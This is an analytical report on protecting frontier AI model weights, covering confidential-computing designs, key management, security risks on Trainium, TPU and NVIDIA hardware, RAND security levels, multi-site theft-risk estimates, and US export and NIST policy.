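Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a bridged system that the company was developing. Most of the serving software runs on an untrusted side, where engineers can change it often. A small loader in a separate virtual machine decrypts the weights, sends them to the accelerator and returns encrypted results.

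The rest of the system treats the loader as a "virtual accelerator". The loader accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's secure build server, which is meant to ensure that several engineers have reviewed the code. A trusted platform module (TPM), a component that records measurements during start-up, proves to a key server that the right loader is running.

The hypervisor keeps the loader apart from the untrusted software, so the design fails if an attacker controls the hypervisor. Anthropic acknowledged this, saying that methods for sharing encrypted CPU memory with an accelerator were not well established and that it would rely on its cloud providers to secure the hypervisor and the building.

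This threat model is much weaker than the white paper's. The loader protects weights from an intruder in Anthropic's serving software, which is large and changes often, but not from the cloud provider.

Anthropic also suggested limiting how fast data can leave servers that hold readable weights. At 1 megabyte per second, for example, a thief would need more than four days to copy a 397 GB model. This limit requires no special accelerator, but it would not slow someone who reads the memory through the hypervisor and sends the data by another route.

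### Preparing the model and its key

Before deployment, the owner encrypts the weights with one key and protects that key with a second key, which stays on a key server. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to put the server.

- **The cloud provider's key service** is the most convenient, and may already support attestation. But an attacker who takes over the owner's cloud administrator account can edit the access policy and decrypt the weights. The provider could also bypass the policy.
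- **A server that the owner runs elsewhere** removes both of those risks. The owner then has to secure the server and its network connection, and write software that validates attestation reports correctly.
- **A server inside the enclave** generates the key there and never lets it out. According to the white paper, RAND effectively requires this for SL4 and SL5, its top two security levels. Some enclaves have no permanent storage, however, so one might have to run continuously to preserve the key.

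The owner should log every use of the key, wherever the server is. For especially dangerous models, the owner could keep the server offline except when an enclave needs to load the weights.

The owner also has to revoke old enclave versions' access to the key. Otherwise an attacker could start an approved version with a known flaw, pass attestation, get the key and exploit the flaw.

None of this helps if a readable copy of the weights remains on a training server. The owner can destroy that copy after encrypting the model, or train the model inside a TEE as well. Destroying the copy is easier but leaves the weights exposed until then.

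### Building software worth attesting

Attestation proves which program is running, but the program could still be malicious. An approved loader with a back door would receive the key.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want every party to be able to inspect the loader's source code. The loader should work with many models and hold no secrets, so that anyone can examine it without learning anything about a particular model.

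The parties also need to know that the finished program matches the source. With a reproducible build, each party compiles the code separately and gets an identical file, so they would notice if a compromised build machine produced a different one. Every step has to be reproducible, including the packaging of the final machine image. If a reproducible build is impossible, specialists can use binary analysis to compare the program with its source, or the parties can rely on a program that a trusted third party has already checked.

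Third-party libraries and build tools can bring in malicious code too, so the white paper recommends an almost empty base image with as few additions as possible. It cites a 2016 security talk showing that the tools for building Intel SGX enclaves came from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have inserted malicious code into them.

### Systemic and introduced risks

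Pattern Labs and Anthropic call a risk systemic if it comes from components a lab has to rely on, and introduced if it comes from how the lab builds or configures its own system.

| Area | Systemic | Introduced |
|---|---|---|
| CPU enclave | Hardware flaws, side channels, physical attacks, hypervisor bugs | Leaving debug mode available, bugs in the loader |
| Accelerator | Flaws that expose memory or debugging features | Failing to turn on available protections |
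| Keys | Broken encryption, theft of a key that signs attestation reports | Loose access policies, using one key for too much data |
| Supply chain | Tampering at a hardware or software vendor | A compromised build machine or developer's computer |

A lab can reduce introduced risks through careful design, outside reviews and simulated attacks. It has less control over systemic risks, but it can install fixes promptly. For SL5, the white paper repeats RAND's recommendation to employ experts who look for unknown flaws in the components.

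This division is less clear for a bridged accelerator. Failing to turn on memory isolation is an introduced risk when the chip has that feature. If the chip lacks it, the lab can only choose another chip or trust the provider.

### On a rented Trainium server

An AWS customer would have to treat the whole Trainium2 instance as the enclave. A Nitro Enclave on the same server would not work, because the accelerators stay outside it. The enclave would have to send the unencrypted weights to the surrounding instance, from which it is supposed to isolate them.

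The customer can build a loader image that its own administrators can't log in to, as AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* recommends, and use AWS's attestation to release the key only to that image. The less trusted serving software could run on a separate instance. According to AWS's *Attestable AMIs*, if an intruder altered the loader's image in a way that survived a restart, the measurements would change and the instance would fail its next check.

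The loader also needs AWS's Neuron driver, which operates the chips. A SentinelOne researcher found flaws in this driver that could let a program access registers or memory outside its permitted range, and AWS has fixed them. A loader image with the old driver would still pass attestation until the customer removed that image from the approved list.

The customer cannot control the hypervisor, the accelerator's firmware, or the host's settings for which memory each device can access, and cannot encrypt the link to the chip. The customer depends on AWS to secure all of these.

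### On a rented TPU server

Google does not allow TPUs on confidential VMs, so the loader would have to run in an ordinary VM, whose memory the hypervisor can read.

Google Cloud's *TPU machines in accelerator-optimized machine family* lists Intel's Sapphire Rapids as the CPU for TPU v5p. Google Cloud uses the same CPU generation for its confidential H100 machines, so the CPU is not the obstacle. But putting the loader in a CVM would still leave the weights readable in the transfer buffer, unless the TPU could decrypt them or safely access private memory.

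Customers have full administrative control inside a TPU virtual machine and can install their own operating system. On Ironwood, each virtual machine takes up a whole host with four chips, so customers do not share a host. Most Trillium virtual machines take up half a host.

Google Cloud's *Use a custom OS image* shows what a customer would need to change to build a locked-down loader. The standard setup lets every user on the virtual machine read from and write to the TPU, so the customer should give only the loader that access. The links between TPUs require Google's vBar agent, a program that runs with extensive privileges, so the customer would have to inspect it or trust Google's version. Some settings come from a Google server at start-up, so the image alone does not determine how the machine behaves.

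Google Cloud offers Secure Boot for TPU virtual machines, which helps block altered start-up software. However, its instructions for custom images do not mention a signed report that an outside key server could check. The owner of the weights would have to rely on Google's assurance that the right software was requesting the key.

| Step | Trainium2 | TPU |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt the weights before upload | Customer | Customer |
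| Build and lock down the loader | Customer, with AWS's driver | Customer, with Google's agent |
| Verify the loader before releasing the key | Customer, using a report AWS signs | No documented procedure |
| Keep the hypervisor away from the weights | AWS | Google |
| Control the host's device access and memory mapping | AWS | Google |
| Secure the accelerator's firmware | AWS | Google |
| Protect the links and hardware from tapping | AWS | Google |

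### Later designs and other software methods

Later projects have mostly used accelerators with native support for confidential computing. *EnclaveX* (2026), a design that combines CPU and GPU enclaves, names NVIDIA's GPUs and Graphcore's AI chips as examples of accelerators with TEEs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes NVIDIA's technology as the most mature platform for AI and lists NEAR AI Cloud, RedPill, Venice, Tinfoil and Chutes among the companies offering confidential inference in production.

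Many of these services aim to protect users' data, not a developer's weights. For example, the AI developer Cohere designed its Model Vault Encrypted service to hide prompts and responses from the infrastructure operator, according to its *Security Model*. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a way of preparing a model that is closer to the white paper's method. Red Hat packages the model as an encrypted container image, which can't be used until it reaches an attested TEE. These examples provide little evidence that a bridged design would work securely on Trainium or TPUs.

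A developer could run the model inside a CPU enclave instead of on an accelerator. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a review of research on serving language models, reports that CPU enclaves run short of memory bandwidth at 70 billion parameters. That makes them impractical for frontier models, which are much larger.

Homomorphic encryption would let any chip run a model without decrypting its weights, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that it could not yet handle the scale and speed that AI inference requires.

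## Where can frontier model weights run when a lab uses several kinds of chip?

Where frontier model weights can run depends more on who controls the building than on which chip is used. At a site the lab guards, or with a domestic cloud provider it trusts, almost any accelerator can be adequate against criminals and lone insiders. In a partner's data centre abroad, the lab needs accelerators with native support for confidential computing, and even these are unlikely to stop a state that physically controls the machines.

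### The fleets in late 2026

Anthropic has the most varied chip fleet of the leading labs. It trains and runs Claude on Trainium, TPUs and NVIDIA GPUs. By October 2025, Claude was running on a million Trainium2 chips across three US states, according to *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* (Albergotti, 2025). Anthropic's 2026 filing for a stock-market listing also includes AMD GPUs, with the first due in 2027. The table groups the deals in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) by chip type.

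| Chips | Suppliers | Approximate value | Confidential computing for customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPUs | Google, Broadcom and others | $401–426 billion | None yet; announced for TPU 8tx |
| Trainium and other AWS chips | Amazon | At least $110 billion | Attestation of the software, but not of the Trainium chip |
| NVIDIA GPUs | SpaceXAI, Microsoft, Nscale, Lambda | $251 billion | Native support on Hopper and Blackwell; announced for Rubin |
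| AMD GPUs | AMD | Over $20 billion | Announced for the MI455X |

These amounts mix minimums, maximums and estimates, and some of the deals run into the 2030s. About two-thirds of the money goes to Amazon and the suppliers of TPUs. Anthropic's firmest commitments are for the chips with the least documented protection. It owes Google and Amazon minimum payments until 2033 and 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity, but it can leave most of its NVIDIA deals more easily. From early 2027, for example, it can end the SpaceXAI deal with 90 days' notice.

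OpenAI relies mainly on NVIDIA, but in October 2025 it announced deals with AMD and Broadcom. In June 2026, OpenAI and Broadcom presented Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, designed for running language models. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports that Broadcom expected Microsoft and other partners to have the first chips in commercial use by the end of the year, with larger volumes in 2027. The Decoder reports that Microsoft is likely to buy 40% of the chips, so many of them will probably be in buildings that OpenAI doesn't control.

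Google's position is the simplest, because it runs its own Gemini models on its own TPUs.

### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, RAND, 2024) identifies 38 ways to attack model weights and defines five security levels, each meant to withstand stronger attackers than the level below it.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
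| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or look for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of these institutions |

RAND recommends SL4 or SL5 for frontier models. The experts it consulted agreed overwhelmingly on the value of confidential computing, one of only two subjects on which they did so, elsiejang1 reports. At SL4, RAND sets three requirements for it:

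1. The trusted execution environment (TEE) must protect against physical attacks.
2. The key that encrypts the weights must originate inside the TEE and never leave it.
3. The TEE must run only signed, audited code that the owner has specified in advance. This code may output the model's responses, but never the weights, the key or intermediate values.

None of the accelerators available to customers clearly meets all three.

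| Requirement | Confidential NVIDIA GPU | Trainium2 | Rented TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical protection | Only against basic attacks; the CPU's memory is open to interposers | None documented for the accelerator | None documented for the accelerator |
| Key stays in the TEE | Possible, with a key server inside the CPU enclave | No; the hypervisor could read it | No; the loader runs in an ordinary virtual machine |
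| Only audited code | Possible, through attestation | Partly; the owner cannot verify the accelerator's firmware | No documented way to verify it from outside |

A lab with confidential NVIDIA GPUs can meet the second and third requirements itself, but it cannot add physical protection to a chip it has already bought. RAND noted this weakness in the H100 in 2024.

SL5 is further away. In 2024, RAND estimated that some of the necessary measures could take five years, according to SecurityWeek, and considered it infeasible at the time to protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts with measures that labs must plan years ahead, such as buildings and hardware purchases, with a target of 2028 or 2029. Anthropic has already reserved TPU capacity for delivery up to 2031, so the security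 features of those chips will affect whether it can reach SL5.

### What the labs have committed to

OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed confidential accelerators in May 2024. OpenAI put them first in a list of security measures for advanced AI. The highest level of Google DeepMind's framework includes confidential TPUs, and at that level people should generally be unable to access the weights, even by working together. A year later, Anthropic and Pattern Labs published a design for confidential inference.

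These documents describe good security, but they are not promises to keep weights off chips that lack it. Anthropic prefers native support in its design, but it runs Claude on Trainium and TPUs.

Outsiders can't easily tell which RAND security level a lab has reached. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4. If that is still roughly right, most labs have more basic security problems to fix before the choice of accelerator becomes their main weakness.

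### Are weights only as secure as the least secure chip?

elsiejang1 argues that model weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre that holds them. This is a good approximation when one site is much worse than the others.

Suppose a lab keeps copies of the same weights at *n* sites, and the chance of theft at each over some period is *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ. The weights stay secret only if thieves fail everywhere. If the risks are independent, the chance of that is the product of the chances that they fail at each site, so the total risk of theft is:

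1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

If a lab uses two good sites with a risk of 0.1% each and a poor one with a risk of 5%, the total risk is 1 − 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.95, or about 5.2%. Without the poor site, it falls to 0.2%. The site risks in this example are invented, since nobody has published reliable estimates for real data centres.

The total risk cannot be lower than the risk at the worst site. Even perfect security at the two good sites would only reduce it from 5.2% to 5%, while halving the risk at the poor site would reduce it to 2.7%. A lab with a limited security budget should therefore usually spend it on the worst site or stop keeping the weights there.

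But the number of copies also matters. Fifty good sites with a risk of 0.1% each have a total risk of 4.9%, almost as much as the single poor site. A lab that looked only at its least secure chip would miss this combined risk.

The argument also applies only to chips that hold the frontier model's weights, so a poorly protected accelerator that runs only smaller models adds no risk to them. A lab could therefore restrict its most sensitive weights to its best-protected machines. elsiejang1 accepts this, but warns that the rule becomes harder to follow as a fleet grows more varied.

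Anthropic has built software that distributes work across its Trainium chips, TPUs and GPUs, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026). This lowers costs and makes the company less dependent on any one supplier. A rule that kept a popular model off two-thirds of this capacity would be expensive, especially as Anthropic says customers already want more computing power than it has.

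The risk at a site depends on much more than the chip. A TPU that lacks a confidential mode but sits in a well-guarded Google data centre may be safer than a GPU that has one in a building run by a hostile state.

### Risks that sites share

The formula assumes that thefts at different sites are independent, but a lab's sites may run the same serving software, accept the same administrators' passwords and receive updates from the same build server. An attacker who compromises any of these could reach the weights at every site.

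A simple way to include this is to add a shared risk, *c*, of a failure that exposes every copy:

1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

If *c* is 2%, the total risk is about 7.1% with the poor site and 2.2% without it. Removing that site still helps a lot, but better chips at the two good sites would then barely reduce the risk, because nearly all the remaining risk is shared.

Correlated failures can also make the original formula overestimate the risk. If all fifty good sites had the same weakness, so that thieves broke into either all of them or none, the total risk would be 0.1% instead of 4.9%. A lab therefore needs to know why its sites might fail, as well as how often.

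If a lab closes its weakest site, a determined state attacker will try the next weakest, which raises the risk there. Closing the weakest site may therefore help less than the formula suggests.

Even if a lab runs inference confidentially, a thief could copy the same weights from its training clusters, which often lack the protection available for inference. NVIDIA documents no fast way to train confidentially across many servers, and Google intends TPU 8tx only for small-scale training. At Anthropic, serving customers took at most 27% of computing costs in the first half of 2026, and most of the rest went on training, research and internal use. Albergotti reports that in 2025 the company also used some of its inference chips for training in the evenings.

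Insecure backups are another risk, which Anthropic and Pattern Labs mention but leave out of their design. Similarly, if researchers can download the weights for their experiments, a thief can get them by bribing a researcher or stealing a password, and all attestation checks will still pass.

Protecting weights also doesn't protect a lab's research. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a valuable training technique may exist in source code, messages and people's heads, and that someone can pass it on in a short conversation. A rival that steals such techniques may be able to build a similar model without stealing any weights.

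### Three places to run a model

| Site | Main attackers | Accelerators that suffice | What else the lab needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's own guarded site | Its own staff, intruders using their accounts, agents of a foreign state | Any, if the lab controls the host | Limits on staff access and outgoing data; hardware inspections |
| A large domestic cloud | The provider's staff, and intruders in its systems | Native support is best; Trainium2 or TPUs if the lab trusts the provider | Its own key server where possible; audits; strict separation of the provider's staff |
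| A partner's data centre abroad | Technicians, the operator and the local state | Only those with native support that the lab can verify | Trusted guards, seals and an inventory of machines; less sensitive models |

**The lab's own site.** Google's Gemini is the closest example. The lab that owns the weights also chooses the hypervisor, administrators and guards, so it doesn't need a chip to protect the weights from an untrusted operator. Native support for confidential computing would still help protect them from the lab's own administrators. To defend against an attacker at SL4, the lab would also have to give physical access and control of the host's software to different people.

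Few labs own all their infrastructure, however. UA.News reports that under a strategy called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases computing capacity while partners provide the land and power and run the data centres day to day. Anthropic would have more control than in an ordinary cloud, but another company's technicians could still enter the building. NVIDIA's "confidential bare metal" is meant for this kind of arrangement, though NVIDIA has not yet explained how a lab can verify the machines.

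In **a large domestic cloud**, the most likely thief is a dishonest employee of the provider or an intruder using an employee's account. A lab that trusts the provider's controls against them can use Trainium2 or TPUs, but it can verify its own software before releasing the key that decrypts the weights only on Trainium2.

The largest clouds offer few options for a lab that wants native support for confidential computing. AWS documents no such support for its NVIDIA GPUs, and the confidential machines on Azure and Google Cloud suit smaller models. To run a frontier model, a lab may have to get a confidential server with eight Blackwell GPUs from a smaller provider or through a special agreement.

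The operator may also be a competitor. SpaceXAI develops its own models, and Anthropic is renting up to $120.5 billion worth of NVIDIA capacity from it. A contract can forbid SpaceXAI from copying Claude's weights, but confidential mode would make copying much harder. The case for native support is stronger here than when the operator is a cloud company that earns its money from keeping customers' secrets.

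**A partner's data centre abroad.** Forkast reports that Anthropic has a six-year, $10 billion deal with Volta Infra for a site in Norway that houses NVIDIA's Vera Rubin systems. Norway is a US ally, so the main danger is probably another country's intelligence service recruiting a technician, rather than the Norwegian government. NVIDIA has so far only announced confidential computing for these racks, so a lab should insist on a working attestation procedure before it sends frontier weights to such a site.

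No accelerator on sale can adequately protect the weights in a country whose government might order the operator to copy them, because the state could attack the CPU's memory instead of the accelerator, and the data center's guards would obey the state. The safest option is for the lab to send such countries only models whose theft it could tolerate, and to serve its most capable models over the network from its home country. This adds some delay, and customers whose data must stay in their own country could not use those models.

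### Should labs require native support?

Supporters of a strict requirement want a signed report from the accelerator so that the owner of the weights does not have to rely on the provider's assurances. One rule for all chips would also be easier to enforce than separate judgements about each provider, particularly when software moves models between chips automatically.

A requirement could also change what manufacturers build, since Google's representative linked confidential TPUs to customer demand. Anthropic has deals for at least $400 billion of TPU capacity, so it should have some influence over the design of later TPUs.

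Defenders of platform security answer that a chip is only one part of a system. Google's head of AI infrastructure, Amin Vahdat, argues that designing the whole system together gives "the highest layers of security", according to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud presses full-stack AI edge with new TPUs* (2026). A company that controls the chip, server, software and building can remove administrators' access at every level. It can also protect training clusters, where NVIDIA's confidential mode is of little use. A ban on chips without native support for confidential computing would leave Anthropic with far less computing capacity and would not stop its own staff from stealing weights.

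The main disagreement is over whether to treat the operator as an attacker. Platform isolation and strong physical security can reasonably substitute for native support against most criminals and individual insiders, but not against the operator, who controls both. This favours native support for sensitive weights at a competitor's site or abroad, and a more flexible policy with a trusted domestic cloud.

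To defend against the strongest attackers, a lab needs both TEEs and physical security. RAND's SL4 requirements include physical protection, and current TEEs do not provide enough of it by themselves. A lab that bought confidential GPUs and spent less on guards would be relying on protection that the chip makers don't promise.

### US export policy

The choice of site is becoming more important because the US government is encouraging companies to export complete AI systems. President Trump's Executive Order 14320 set up a programme to promote packages that combine hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. The Commerce Department now calls it the American SI ("Super Intelligence") Exports Program.

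The department selected the first 33 consortia on 16 November 2026, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). Their packages get faster export reviews, help from US diplomats and priority referrals for federal finance. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* reports that the department chose the groups from 78 applications and that their leaders include Microsoft and IBM.

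Each of these packages had to include security measures for its AI models, but the department left the details to the applicants. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) refers applicants to the Cybersecurity Framework or Special Publication 800-53B of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), or to comparable frameworks. The selection criteria do not mention confidential computing or the protection of model weights, so a consortium could meet them with accelerators whose memory a foreign operator can read.

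On 30 November, the programme opened to companies that want support for a single foreign deal. They need to supply only the parts the deal requires, so the security of an exported model may depend even more on what the buyer asks for.

In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in June that the programme could end up approving deals that companies would have made anyway. They want the government to use it as a tool of economic policy. One way to do so would be to set security conditions, reserving the fastest reviews and best financing for packages that protect frontier weights with verifiable hardware.

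The US government briefly had rules for exporting model weights. In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule introduced a licence requirement for the weights of the most advanced closed models. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, with an exception for companies from the United States and some allies. Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions On AI Technologies* (2025) explains that the rule was meant to ensure that companies stored such weights abroad only under strict security conditions.

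The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule. In November 2026, it formally cancelled it, including the controls on weights, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). The replacement concentrates on who uses advanced chips:

- Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries.
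- Suppliers also need a licence for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk that chips will reach prohibited users. Recipients with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports.
- Most shipments to the United Arab Emirates still need a licence, but the government will normally approve them.

These rules may stop a Chinese company from renting a large cluster abroad, but they do not require the cluster's operator to protect an American lab's weights from the operator's own technicians. Under the exemption for US companies, an American owner makes it less likely that the chips will go to a prohibited user, but the building may still have local staff and a local government that can give them orders.

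### The gap in NIST's guidance

NIST has published its IR 8320 series of reports on hardware security since 2021. One report covers TEEs, but only on CPUs and in virtual machines. As of early 2026, elsiejang1 found nothing in the series about confidential accelerators. NIST had last updated its guidance on confidential computing in February 2023, five months before NVIDIA shipped the feature on the H100.

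Because of this gap, buyers have no common way to compare vendors. They can require "confidential computing" in a call for tenders, but AWS, AMD and the Confidential Computing Consortium use that term differently. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, part of a later security guide, lists products such as AMD's SEV, Intel's TDX and Nitro Enclaves, but no confidential accelerator.

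elsiejang1 proposes that NIST extend its guidance to model weights, inference systems and the handling of keys inside accelerators. In December 2025, elsiejang1 also suggested to the Commerce Department that confidential accelerators were relevant to how the exports programme judges technology, assesses national security and promotes American standards.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, by Thiergart and colleagues, is a possible starting point from outside NIST. Its 43 controls, in ten families, form an overlay (a set of additions for a special purpose) to SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls. The exports programme already refers to SP 800-53B, which selects basic sets of controls from the same catalogue, so the government could add requirements for model weights without inventing a new system.

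SL5 would be too demanding for most exported models. A useful standard could instead set several levels and specify for each whether the accelerator must block the host, encrypt its links and give outside customers signed evidence. It would also need to specify which physical attacks the whole server, including the CPU, must withstand.
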